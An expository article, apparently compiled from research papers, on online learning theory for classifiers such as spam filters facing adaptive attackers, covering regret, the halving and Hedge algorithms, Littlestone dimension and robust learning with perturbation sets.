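# Online learning against adaptive attackers: classifiers that keep learning while under attack

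## The prediction game, regret and robust classification

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Spam filters, malware scanners and the filters that screen requests to chatbots are classifiers with two categories, harmful and harmless, and all of them face people who profit from their errors. Engineers usually build a classifier once, by collecting labelled examples, fitting a rule to most of them and measuring its accuracy on the rest, and then deploy it. In online learning, the program instead predicts, receives the right answer and revises its rule before the next prediction. The mathematical theory of online learning goes back to the 1980s, and its central guarantees need no assumption about where the inputs come from, so they hold even when an attacker chooses every input. This makes the theory an obvious candidate for defending classifiers under attack, although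 it does not always guarantee what a defender wants.

### One filter, one spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took a spam filter of the kind then standard, naive Bayes, and trained it on the Ling-Spam collection, which holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes gives each word a score, the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. On held-out messages the filter missed 94 of the 481 spams and flagged two legitimate messages by mistake, an accuracy of 96.7%. Dalvi and colleagues then let a simulated spammer, who knew the scores, add up to 20 words to each spam. The spammer chose words typical of legitimate mail, each of which pulled the total down, and the filter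 missed all 481. Its measured accuracy fell only to 83.3%, because nobody had touched the legitimate mail. (A filter that let everything through would have scored 83.4%.)

Accuracy on a fixed test set estimates the average error over whatever process produced that set. It predicts future performance only if the same process keeps producing the inputs, an assumption called stationarity, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) discuss in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* A spammer can violate this assumption at will by writing messages after the filter is in place and looking for its errors. One error is enough, because a fixed filter will pass every copy of a message it has passed once. The spammer doesn't need inside knowledge either. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that earlier work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier, and gave efficient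 algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes on word counts. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, then sends variants. The number of variants needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and if the filter never changes, the attacker has as long as necessary to send them.

Some definitions make the spammer's advantage exact. The perturbation set U(x) of an input x contains the altered versions of x that the attacker may submit in its place. For the spammer above, U(x) is the message x with up to 20 words added, and if the vocabulary offers 10,000 further words there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to add exactly 20 of them. An adversarial example is a member of U(x) that the classifier gets wrong. The robust loss of a classifier h on an input x with true label y is 1 if U(x) contains any adversarial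 example and 0 if it contains none:

robust loss = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y].

On the spam in Ling-Spam, the naive Bayes filter had an average ordinary loss of about 20% and a robust loss of 100%.

The natural remedy is to retrain. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that estimates the probability that each message is disguised spam. On mail doctored to fool the first filter, it missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that the second filter works because the defender moves last, and that if the spammer leaves the spam unaltered, it misclassifies some messages that the first filter got right. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns, the filter's performance swung between two values and never settled. After one retraining, the filter treated words that the spammer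 had borrowed from legitimate mail as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. After the next, it no longer did, and the spammer used them again.

### The game and the halving bound

Online learning theory replaces the test set by a game. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, state its usual form. In each of T rounds:

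1. The adversary selects an input and its label, and shows the learner the input.
2. The learner predicts the label and announces the prediction.
3. The adversary reveals the label.

The learner may use every past input and label. For a spam filter, the third step requires someone to report the filter's mistakes promptly and truthfully, which is a strong assumption.

No learner can do well here without some restriction, since the adversary could label at random. Theorists therefore compare the learner with a class H of classifiers. If some classifier in H makes no error on the whole sequence, the setting is realizable, and the quantity of interest is the mistake bound, the largest number of errors that an adversary can force. If none need be faultless, the setting is agnostic, and the quantity of interest is the regret:

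regret = learner's mistakes − mistakes of the best single classifier in H, chosen in hindsight.

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, use the same definition but allow any loss function instead of a count of mistakes.

The halving algorithm gives the simplest mistake bound. Let H contain N classifiers, one of which never errs. The learner keeps a list of the classifiers that have not yet erred and predicts by majority vote. Each time the prediction is wrong, at least half the listed classifiers were wrong too, and the learner removes them. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M classifiers remain. The one that never errs is always among them, so N/2^M ≥ 1, and therefore M ≤ log₂ N.

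Suppose, for instance, that a filter reduces each message to a whole-number suspicion score x, and that H holds the 1,024 rules "flag the message if x is at least k", for k from 1 to 1,024. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, the learner errs at most ten times. An adversary can force all ten mistakes. It first sends a message with score 512, which half the rules flag. If the learner breaks ties by flagging, the adversary declares the message harmless, which leaves the rules with k from 513 to 1,024. It then does the same with scores 768, 896, 960 and so on. Each mistake halves the number of remaining rules, so only k = 1,024 is left after the tenth. The learner then makes no more mistakes, however long the game lasts.

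A learner that simply patches its errors, by contrast, always uses the lowest threshold that fits every example so far. If the adversary sends scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, and labels each one harmless, each correction eliminates only one rule and the learner makes 1,023 errors. Like the earlier learner, it updates after every error and never repeats one, so updating does not explain the difference in their error counts.

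The halving bound has limits even when its assumption holds. A linear filter with 10,000 word weights and a threshold, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a class of up to 2^320,032 classifiers. For that class, the bound is 320,032 mistakes, and no computer could store the full list of classifiers.

### Littlestone's tree and the VC dimension

The size of a class is a crude measure of its difficulty. A class in which each classifier flags exactly one input and passes all others may be infinite, yet a learner that passes everything until its first mistake will make at most one, because that mistake identifies the right classifier. The exact measure is the Littlestone dimension, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone. It is defined using complete binary trees in which each node above the leaves holds an input and has one branch for each label. The class shatters a tree of depth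 d if, for each of the 2^d paths from root to leaf, it contains a classifier that gives each input on the path the label of the branch the path follows. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters trees of every depth.

An adversary plays straight from the tree. It presents the root, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch with the opposite label, and repeats. After d rounds the learner has made d mistakes, and some classifier in the class still fits every label. (A learner that randomises suffers less, but an adversary that picks each branch by a coin toss still forces d/2 mistakes on average.)

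No adversary can force the best learner to make more than d mistakes. For a given input, divide the surviving classifiers by the label they give it. At most one of the two groups can have dimension d, because if both did, joining their trees beneath the input would give a tree of depth d + 1. The learner predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension, so each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the survivors by at least one. After d mistakes, all the survivors give the same label to every input. For the 1,024 thresholds, the tree is the binary search described above, and the dimension is 10.

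For independent random data, learning depends on a different measure, the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Now suppose the suspicion score can be any real number and H contains every threshold on the line. H can label any single point either way, but no threshold flags the lower of two points and passes the higher. The VC dimension of H is therefore 1, nearly the smallest possible value.

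The Littlestone dimension of the same class is infinite, because an adversary can force an error in every round. It sends the score ½, contradicts the prediction, and moves to the midpoint of whichever half is still consistent with its answers, ¼ or ¾. It can repeat this indefinitely, since a whole interval of thresholds always still fits its answers. If the scores instead come independently from one fixed distribution, a learner that uses any consistent threshold errs in round t only if the new score is one of the two nearest to the true threshold among the t seen so far, which has probability at most 2/t. Over a million rounds that adds up to fewer than 29 expected mistakes, compared with the million an adversary can force.

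A computer that stores the threshold in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 thresholds, so halving makes at most 64 mistakes. In one dimension, then, an attacker can force unlimited mistakes only if the threshold has unlimited precision. With thousands of dimensions, finite precision still limits the mistakes, but the limit is so large, like the 320,032 above, that the case with infinitely many classifiers is the better guide to what an attacker can do.

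Alon and colleagues restate the general result that a class is online learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension d is finite. Online learnable means that some learner's average regret per round tends to zero against every adversary. They also proved that the best possible regret over T rounds is of order √(dT), removing the logarithmic factor in earlier upper bounds.

### Hedge

Halving fails if no classifier is perfect, because a single mistake can eliminate the best one. Any deterministic learner fails too. Suppose H contains only two rules, "flag everything" and "pass everything". An adversary that can work out the learner's next prediction can make it wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two rules is wrong at most T/2 times. The regret is then at least T/2, an average of at least 1/2 per round however long the game runs, so the learner must randomise.

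The Hedge algorithm assigns a weight to each of its N classifiers, which are called experts. Each expert starts with weight 1. In every round, the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its prediction. When the label arrives, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and η is a fixed learning rate.

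For example, with three filters, A, B and C, and η = ln 2, each error halves the weight of the filter that made it.

| Round | Filters in error | Probability of A, B, C | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | A | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 4 | C | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | A | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 | 0.29 |

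The learner's expected total is 2.42 mistakes. C, the best filter in hindsight, makes one, so the regret is 1.42. C's error in round 4 reduces its weight but does not disqualify it, and after round 6 it has two thirds of the total weight.

The general bound comes from tracking the total weight. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, an inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the total is multiplied in that round by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds it is at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected total loss. It is also at least the weight of the best expert alone, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's loss. Taking logarithms gives

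L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) turns the right-hand side into √(T ln N / 2). With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most 186 mistakes, under 2% of rounds. Over a million rounds it is at most 1,862, under 0.2%. Doubling the number of experts to 2,048 raises the first figure only to 195. A defender can afford a great many experts, at least as far as regret goes; the computing bill grows in proportion to N.

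But low regret does not guarantee a useful filter, because regret only measures how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best expert. Suppose that each of the 1,024 filters misses at least 40% of what a particular spammer sends. Over 10,000 such messages, the best filter makes at least 4,000 mistakes, and Hedge may add 186. The regret bound holds, but the filter is useless. Having many experts doesn't help if they share a weakness, as a thousand variants of naive Bayes would if the same 20 added words fooled them all. The attacker can also weaken the benchmark without fooling every expert at once. If it fools only filter A in odd rounds and only filter B in even ones, each errs half the time. A learner that also errs half the time then has zero regret, even though one of the two filters was right in every round. Dynamic regret addresses this problem by allowing the comparator to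 change from round to round, but its guarantees are weaker. Barreno and colleagues point out in their 2010 paper that a defender has to keep both the experts' loss and the regret low, and that online game theory deals only with the regret. Reducing the experts' loss is a matter of ordinary engineering.

### What the adversary sees

An oblivious adversary fixes its whole sequence of moves before the first round, while an adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing the learner's past behaviour, as a spammer with a test account can. Hedge's bound holds against both, provided that the adversary commits to its move in each round before the learner draws its random number. The derivation goes round by round and doesn't depend on how the losses are chosen.

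Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, proved the stronger result that when the score is ordinary regret, the adversary has an optimal strategy that ignores the learner's moves, so adapting does not help it in the worst case. They stress that the result depends on the score. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed classifier on the inputs that actually arrived, even though a spammer facing that classifier would have sent different mail. Policy regret accounts for this.

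Adaptivity also matters a great deal when an operator checks a sample of the traffic by hand. Suppose that the operator inspects a random one message in a hundred to estimate what share of the mail scores above each threshold, that scores are real numbers, and that the spammer can tell which messages were inspected. The spammer can then make each new message score higher than every message inspected so far and lower than every uninspected one. At the end, some threshold has the whole sample below it and the other 99% of the traffic above it. An oblivious adversary cannot do this, because it does not know which messages the operator will pick. An attacker who can see the audit can therefore corrupt the measurement of a classifier as well as its results. Alon and colleagues proved that reliable estimation from a random sample of an adaptive stream is possible exactly for classes with finite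 Littlestone dimension d. For these classes, a simple random sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² messages estimates every share to within ε, except with probability δ.

### The game enters computer security

Dalvi and colleagues had framed spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message lowers the spammer's payoff and each spam delivered raises it. They saw that methods for drifting data were not enough, because those methods let the data change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". In one version of their model, the spammer either can turn a message x into x′ for a penalty of one unit or cannot do so at all, which comes close to specifying a perturbation set. For that version they proved that a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Computing it requires the exact probability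 of every possible message, which neither side has. Playing an equilibrium strategy also means assuming that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic. They mostly studied one move by each side and left the repeated game open.

Regret bounds are appealing in security largely because they assume nothing about the opponent's skill or rationality. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) used them to defend the poorly regarded practice of spending the security budget where the last attacks came. In their model, the defender spreads a fixed budget over the edges of a graph, where each edge is a step an intruder might take from one machine to the next. The attacker sees the allocation and picks a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and raises their share of the budget by a Hedge-type multiplicative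 rule. Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit converges to what it would have been against the best fixed allocation, even though the reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph and never learns what the attacker's targets are worth.

The result depends on the defender adjusting gradually. In Barth and colleagues' example of a web server in front of a more valuable database, the best fixed defence puts half the budget on each. A defender who rushes everything to the database leaves the web server open to attack without effort. Barth and colleagues also require that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender be able to move resources without penalty. Most applications of regret to security need the first condition, because a regret bound counts mistakes without distinguishing one that lets in a ruinous attack.

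Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar (2010) list "online prediction with experts" among the possible defences for classifiers under attack. They extend their one-shot model of attack and defence to an iterated game, in which both players minimise their accumulated cost and know everything that happened in earlier rounds. The experts might be classifiers with different security properties. The defender combines their advice according to past performance, and the attacker may choose a new distribution of inputs in every round. They note that the average regret tends to zero for certain variants of this game, and they see two practical advantages: an attack has to succeed against the whole set of experts, and when one does, the defender can design a new expert against it and add it to the set. They took the regret results from existing theory and described their work on defences as tentative.

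The 2006 paper does not propose this, and its discussion of online learning is mostly a warning. A learner that keeps changing can adapt to new conditions, but an adversary can influence the changes, and a gradual attack may be hard to detect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports substantial evidence that sophisticated attackers know about periodic retraining and try to exploit it. Hedge does not protect against this if the experts themselves retrain on what the attacker sends. Barreno and colleagues (2010) describe experiments in which spam filled with dictionary words taught the SpamBayes filter to treat ordinary words as suspicious, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. If every expert learns from the same spam, they all get worse together, and the regret stays as small as before.

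## Altered inputs: how many mistakes an attacker can force

The prediction game lets the adversary pick any input and does not link a disguised message to its original. A spammer, however, usually starts with a particular message and changes the wording until the filter lets it through. Two papers, from 2021 and 2026, add this kind of disguise to the game and study how many mistakes the attacker can force.

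### A game with disguised inputs

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, gives every clean input x a perturbation set U(x), which the learner knows. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary shows the learner an altered input z.
2. The learner predicts a label.
3. The adversary reveals a clean input x, with z in U(x), and the label y of x.

The learner makes a mistake if its prediction differs from y. The adversary can choose x after seeing the prediction, as long as x could have been altered to produce z. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has robust loss 0 on every revealed pair (x, y), which means it correctly labels every altered version of x, including those the adversary never sent.

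A learner can use Littlestone's algorithm here by ignoring the clean inputs and treating each pair (z, y) as an ordinary example. The perfectly robust classifier labels every z correctly, so the sequence is realizable in the ordinary sense, and the learner makes at most as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension of H. In the realizable setting, altering inputs therefore never lets the attacker force more mistakes than it could without altering them. The learner may make fewer mistakes if it knows U and the clean inputs.

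### A tree of pairs

Ashkezari measures this with a new kind of tree. Each node above the leaves holds a pair of clean inputs, x⁰ and x¹, whose perturbation sets overlap, instead of the single input in Littlestone's tree. The branch labelled 0 means that the clean input was x⁰, with label 0, and the branch labelled 1 means that it was x¹, with label 1. The class H shatters the tree if, for every path from root to leaf, H contains a classifier with robust loss 0 on all the clean inputs that the path selects. The adversarial Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one. If each U(x) contains only x, two perturbation sets overlap only when x⁰ = x¹, so L is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

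The adversary plays from the tree as before. At each node it shows an altered input z that lies in both perturbation sets, so either clean input could have produced it. After the learner predicts, the adversary reveals whichever clean input makes the prediction wrong and follows that branch. It can do this for L rounds, and some classifier will still have robust loss 0 on everything revealed. Therefore, no learner can guarantee fewer than L mistakes.

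If we replace each pair in the tree with an altered input that lies in both perturbation sets, we get an ordinary Littlestone tree of the same depth. So L is at most the Littlestone dimension.

### Shifted scores

The class of 1,024 rules "flag the message if its suspicion score is at least k" has Littlestone dimension 10. Suppose the attacker can shift a message's score by up to r points in either direction. In the first round, the attacker shows the score 512. If the learner flags it, the attacker reveals a harmless message with clean score 512 − r. That message can be altered to score at most 512, so the rules with robust loss 0 are those with k from 513 to 1,024. If the learner passes it, the attacker reveals a harmful message with clean score 512 + r, which leaves the rules with k from 1 to 512. Either answer is a mistake and leaves half the rules, just as in the game without disguises.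 The attacker next shows 768 or 256, depending on which half remains, and by continuing to halve the rules forces ten mistakes whatever r is.

This construction needs clean scores outside the range from 1 to 1,024. With r = 100, for example, the adversary may have to show a score of 3 and then reveal a harmless message with a clean score of −97. The answer changes if clean scores must also lie between 1 and 1,024. An attacker can then raise any harmless message to a score of at least 101, so no rule with k up to 101 is robust on any harmless message. By the same reasoning, no rule with k above 924 is robust on any harmful one. In the game, the 101 lowest rules can therefore serve only as a filter that flags everything, and the 100 highest only as one that passes everything. With the 823 rules in between, that leaves 825 distinct possibilities. For r from 1 to 511, the number of possibilities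 is 1,025 − 2r, and L is its base-2 logarithm, rounded down. That gives 9 mistakes for r = 100, 7 for r = 400 and 4 for r = 500.

A stronger attacker thus forces fewer mistakes. This is because the realizable setting assumes that some rule in H withstands the attack completely. As r grows, fewer rules can do so, which leaves the learner fewer to choose between.

With real-valued scores the difference can be much larger. Let scores run from 0 up to 1, let H contain every threshold from 0 to 1, and let the attacker change any digit after the first decimal place. The perturbation sets are then ten cells of width 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 gives different labels to different versions of a message in the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, so it can't be robust there. Only the 11 thresholds at the cell boundaries matter, and L is 3, because 11 thresholds are enough to fill the 8 leaves of a tree of depth 3 but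 not the 16 leaves of a tree of depth 4. The Littlestone dimension of H is still infinite. A learner that ignored the cells and adjusted its threshold after each error could keep making mistakes within one cell forever, while a learner that knows U makes at most three.

### From pairs to predictions

To prove that the learner never has to make more than L mistakes, Ashkezari first solves an easier problem, the orientation game. The adversary shows the learner two clean inputs, x⁰ and x¹, with overlapping perturbation sets. The learner guesses whether the true example is x⁰ with label 0 or x¹ with label 1, and the adversary then reveals the answer.

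The learner keeps a list of the classifiers that have had robust loss 0 so far. Given a pair, it forms two groups from the list: those that label every altered version of x⁰ as 0, and those that label every altered version of x¹ as 1. No classifier is in both groups, since it would have to give two labels to an altered input that x⁰ and x¹ share, but some are in neither. The learner computes the adversarial Littlestone dimension of each group and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension.

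Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the survivors by at least one. The reason is the same as in Littlestone's algorithm, except that the two trees are joined beneath the pair (x⁰, x¹) instead of a single input. The learner therefore makes at most L mistakes in the orientation game.

In the real game, the learner sees only the altered input z, which could have come from many clean inputs. A clean input x is a candidate for label y if z is in U(x) and some surviving classifier labels every altered version of x as y. The learner compares each candidate for label 0 with each candidate for label 1, using the orientation algorithm to pick the winner of each pair. If a candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts that candidate's label. The two labels cannot both have such a candidate, because one of the two would have lost to the other. If neither label has one, the learner predicts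 1.

If the prediction is wrong, the true clean input, which was among the candidates for the true label, must have lost a match. Otherwise the learner would have predicted correctly. The orientation algorithm therefore got that match wrong, and the learner gives it the correct result. Each mistake in the real game thus corresponds to one mistake by the orientation algorithm, which makes at most L, so the optimal mistake bound is exactly L. Ashkezari extends the result to any number of labels, even infinitely many, by letting the adversary in the orientation game attach two different labels to the pair.

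In the threshold example, revealing the clean input can help the learner. Suppose r = 100 and the adversary shows a score of 512, then reveals a harmless message with a clean score of 450. The adversary could have raised that score to 550, so the learner can discard every rule with k up to 550. If it had seen only the altered score and the label, it could have discarded rules only up to 512. An adversary that wants to force ten mistakes has to choose clean inputs that reveal as little as possible, so it places them r points from the score it shows.

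### When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, Ashkezari compares the learner's mistakes with the smallest total robust loss of any classifier in H:

regret = learner's mistakes − min over h in H of the sum of h's robust losses on the clean pairs (x, y).

The comparison favours the learner. The learner's loss counts only errors on the altered inputs that actually arrive, while the comparator's loss counts every input for which any altered version would have fooled it. If every filter in H has an adversarial example for every spam message, as the naive Bayes filter trained on Ling-Spam had, then the comparator's loss is at least the number of spam messages, and a learner could miss all the spam and still have no regret.

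Ashkezari's learner achieves expected regret of order √(T L log T) over T rounds. It runs Hedge with experts built from the realizable algorithm. Let h* be the best classifier in hindsight. On the rounds where h* has robust loss 0, the realizable algorithm makes at most L mistakes, and it needs to update only after a mistake. If the learner knew in advance which rounds those mistakes fall in, it could update in those rounds alone and make at most L more mistakes than h* has robust losses. Since it doesn't know, it creates one expert for every set of at most L rounds and lets Hedge choose among them. There are roughly T^L experts, and Hedge's bound depends on the logarithm of that number, L log T.

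For the 1,024 thresholds, with L = 10 and T = 10,000, the construction needs about 2.7 × 10³³ experts and has a regret of up to 630. Running Hedge on the 1,024 rules themselves gives a regret of up to 186, since a rule's robust loss is never less than its loss on the inputs that arrive. The construction is worth using only for classes that are infinite or extremely large.

An adversary can force regret of order √(TL) by staying at each level of a shattered tree for T/L rounds and tossing a coin for the label in each round. The learner errs in half the rounds on average. In each block of T/L tosses, the more common label exceeds half the tosses by order √(T/L), and the adversary follows that label's branch. The classifier at the end of the path has robust loss 0 whenever the more common label comes up, so over L blocks it beats the learner by about L√(T/L) = √(TL). This lower bound differs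 from the upper bound by a factor of √(log T), and Ashkezari leaves open whether that factor is necessary. Alon and colleagues had removed it for ordinary online learning. Their learner also works here if it ignores the clean inputs, with regret of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension. Ashkezari's upper bound improves on that only when L log T is smaller than d.

### When the learner is unsure of the perturbation set

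A defender rarely knows exactly what an attacker can change. For the realizable setting, Ashkezari next assumes that the true perturbation map belongs to a finite family G. The learner runs one copy of the earlier algorithm for each map in G and predicts with the majority. It drops every copy that makes a mistake, and when no copies are left, it restores them all and starts a new phase.

The copy with the true map makes at most L mistakes, where L is the dimension for that map. It makes at least one in each completed phase, so there are at most L completed phases. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half the remaining copies, so a completed phase contains at most log₂|G| + 1 mistakes, and the unfinished last phase at most log₂|G|. Ashkezari states the total as (L + 1) log|G|. The count above gives (L + 1) log₂|G| + L. The extra L is needed because the shorter formula would give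 a bound of zero when G contains a single map. If the attacker in the one-decimal example uses one of 16 known grids, each with ten cells, the learner makes at most 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 mistakes.

This bound holds even if the dimensions for the other maps in G are infinite. If all of them are at most some finite L*, a randomised learner that combines the copies with a Hedge-type rule makes L* mistakes in expectation, plus terms of order √(L* log|G|) and log|G|.

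None of this is worthwhile for the 1,024 integer thresholds, because the halving algorithm, run on the altered inputs, makes at most ten mistakes whatever the map is, without using G. Knowing the perturbation set helps when the class has a large or infinite Littlestone dimension and the true map makes L much smaller.

### Random clean data

Ashkezari's adversary chooses the clean inputs as well as the disguises. In some applications an attacker controls only the disguise, such as when someone tampers with images that other people took. The clean pairs (x, y) may then come independently from a fixed distribution, and if the learner also knows U, the problem becomes far easier. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that the number of training examples needed depends on the VC dimension d and not on the perturbation sets. In the realizable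 setting, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, which is the same number, up to a constant factor, as learning without an attacker requires. A modest sample is therefore enough for real-valued thresholds, even though their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Their learner draws many subsamples of the training data, keeping each example with probability ½. To each subsample it fits the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors, and then it takes a majority vote. (The vote itself need not belong to H. For some classes of VC dimension 1, no learner that must output a member of the class succeeds.)

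The proof bounds how often the vote would fail on a training example if the learner had left that example out. Suppose it would fail on q of the examples, each at some particular altered version. A classifier can be wrong at one of these altered versions only if its subsample omitted that example, and at least half of the classifiers whose subsamples omitted it are wrong there. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that at least 1 in 16 subsamples produces a classifier with q/5 or more errors at the q points, and that any one pattern with that many errors comes from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsamples. H must therefore contain classifiers with at least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns of errors. A class of VC dimension d can't produce that many once q exceeds 60d, so the vote fails on at most 60d of the left-out examples, however many there are.

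### Counting successful attacks

The dependence on the Littlestone dimension returns if the learner doesn't know what the attacker can do. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) assumes that the clean pairs are random and that some classifier in H is perfectly robust, but gives the learner no information about U. The attacker knows U and the current filter. When a clean pair (x, y) arrives, the attacker picks an altered version z in U(x). The learner sees z, predicts, and then sees the label y, but never sees x. An attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong.

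Montasser and colleagues observe that the number of successful attacks on any online learner for H is at most the learner's mistake bound. A perfectly robust classifier correctly labels every z that the attacker can send, so the pairs (z, y) form an ordinary realizable sequence, and the mistake bound holds for every such sequence. The same reasoning let an ordinary learner play Ashkezari's game. With Littlestone's algorithm, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension d.

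The cap applies however many attempts the attacker makes, and it doesn't depend on the randomness of the clean data. It also covers several attackers with different methods, and methods invented after the filter went into service, as long as one classifier in H withstands them all. With the 1,024 thresholds, at most ten attacks can succeed. With the linear filter and its 10,000 word weights, at most 320,032 can. The successes can come at any time, so an attacker can delay the last one for years.

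Montasser and colleagues show that, for thresholds, plenty of clean data cannot give the learner a better cap on mistakes, such as one that depends on the VC dimension, even if the learner knows the clean distribution exactly. Suppose the learner knows that half the mail consists of one harmless message with score 1 and the other half of one harmful message with score 1,024. The attacker has a secret number k between 2 and 1,024. It can give the harmless message any score below k, and the harmful message any score from k upwards. The only perfectly robust rule in H is then the one with threshold k, and clean mail carries no information about k.

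The learner has to find k from the attacks. If it deploys a threshold j below k, the attacker waits for the harmless message and raises its score to j, so the filter flags it. The learner finds out only that k is larger than j. If j is above k, the attacker lowers the harmful message's score to j − 1, so the filter misses it, and the learner finds out only that k is smaller than j. The learner is in effect guessing a number and being told "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some k the attacker succeeds at least ½ log₂ 1,023 times, or at least 5 times, against the cap of 10. With real-valued thresholds, the attacker can succeed any number of times, although the VC dimension is 1.

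Much less is known about other classes. The same argument works for any class that contains a long series of thresholds, and every class of large Littlestone dimension d contains at least a short one. The resulting lower bound grows only like log log d. For a class with d = 320,032, the lower bound is 3 successes for the attacker and the upper bound is 320,032. Montasser and colleagues ask whether the true number is always close to d, and whether more clean data would reduce it for some classes.

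### Training against an attack oracle

Defenders would rather make these mistakes before deployment. Montasser and colleagues consider a learner with a perfect attack oracle. Given a filter and a labelled example (x, y), the oracle either returns a member of U(x) that the filter misclassifies or certifies that none exists. The learner can use the oracle without knowing U.

Their simplest method, CycleRobust, goes through the training set repeatedly, calling the oracle on the current filter for each example. If the oracle returns an altered input z, the method gives (z, y) to an online learner for H and continues with the updated filter. It stops after a complete pass in which the oracle finds nothing. The online learner misclassifies every altered input the oracle returns, so the oracle returns at most d of them and the method makes at most d + 1 passes. With the 1,024 thresholds and 1,000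 training examples, that is at most 11 passes and 11,000 calls.

The final filter has robust loss 0 on the training set. It also does well on new data, because at most d altered inputs determine it completely, too few for it to have memorised a large training set. A training set of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples guarantees a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

Montasser and colleagues gave a second algorithm whose training set size depends on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension instead of d. The dual VC dimension is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. It equals the ordinary VC dimension for linear classifiers but can be exponentially larger for other classes. The algorithm needs a smaller training set, but its number of oracle calls is exponential in both dimensions and proportional to d. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, because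 the number-guessing argument also applies to oracle calls, and a class is learnable in this way exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

They asked whether the exponential factor could become polynomial. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) showed that it could, using a majority vote much like the one Hanneke and Shaeiri developed independently. The number of oracle calls is now polynomial in the two VC dimensions, times d. The 2021 paper also raised the more ambitious possibility of removing the dual dimension. Montasser found an obstacle in a related model, where the learner can access the class only through a routine that finds the most robust classifier for a given set of examples. For some classes, a learner that calls this routine fewer times than the dual VC dimension can fail no matter how much data it has.

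### The longest survivor

A perfect attack oracle must find an adversarial example whenever one exists, and Montasser and colleagues note that this is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. In practice, engineers train against search programs that sometimes fail to find one. The longest-survivor method uses such an imperfect attacker to build a defence. It repeatedly draws a fresh clean example and lets the attacker alter it. If the attack succeeds, the online learner updates the filter. Once a filter has survived enough attacks in a row, the method stops and deploys it.

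The required run of failed attacks, n, depends on how many filters the online learner can produce, which is at most d + 1. If a filter would lose to the attacker more than a fraction ε of the time, its chance of surviving n attacks in a row is at most (1 − ε)^n. The chance that any such filter survives is therefore at most (d + 1)(1 − ε)^n. For the 1,024 thresholds, with ε = 1% and a 5% chance of accepting such a filter, n = 540 is enough. The procedure tests at most 11 filters with at most 540 attacks each, for a total of at most 5,940 attacks.

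The deployed filter then loses to that attacker at most 1% of the time. The guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and only if it behaves the same way afterwards. A better search program may find adversarial examples that the training attacker always missed. An attacker that learns from its failures can also look weak during the test and improve later. A filter that keeps updating after deployment retains the cap of ten successes against all such attackers, but its operator has to find out about each success and correct it.

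### What the guarantees require

The mistake bounds assume that H contains a classifier no attacker can fool, and often it doesn't. If the perturbation sets of a spam message and a legitimate message overlap, no classifier is robust on both. Montasser and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a weighted majority vote. It works like Hedge, except that the filter follows the side with more total weight instead of picking an expert at random, so an attacker who can inspect the current filter has no random choices to exploit. After each successful attack, the learner takes every classifier that was fooled and multiplies its weight by a factor η below 1.

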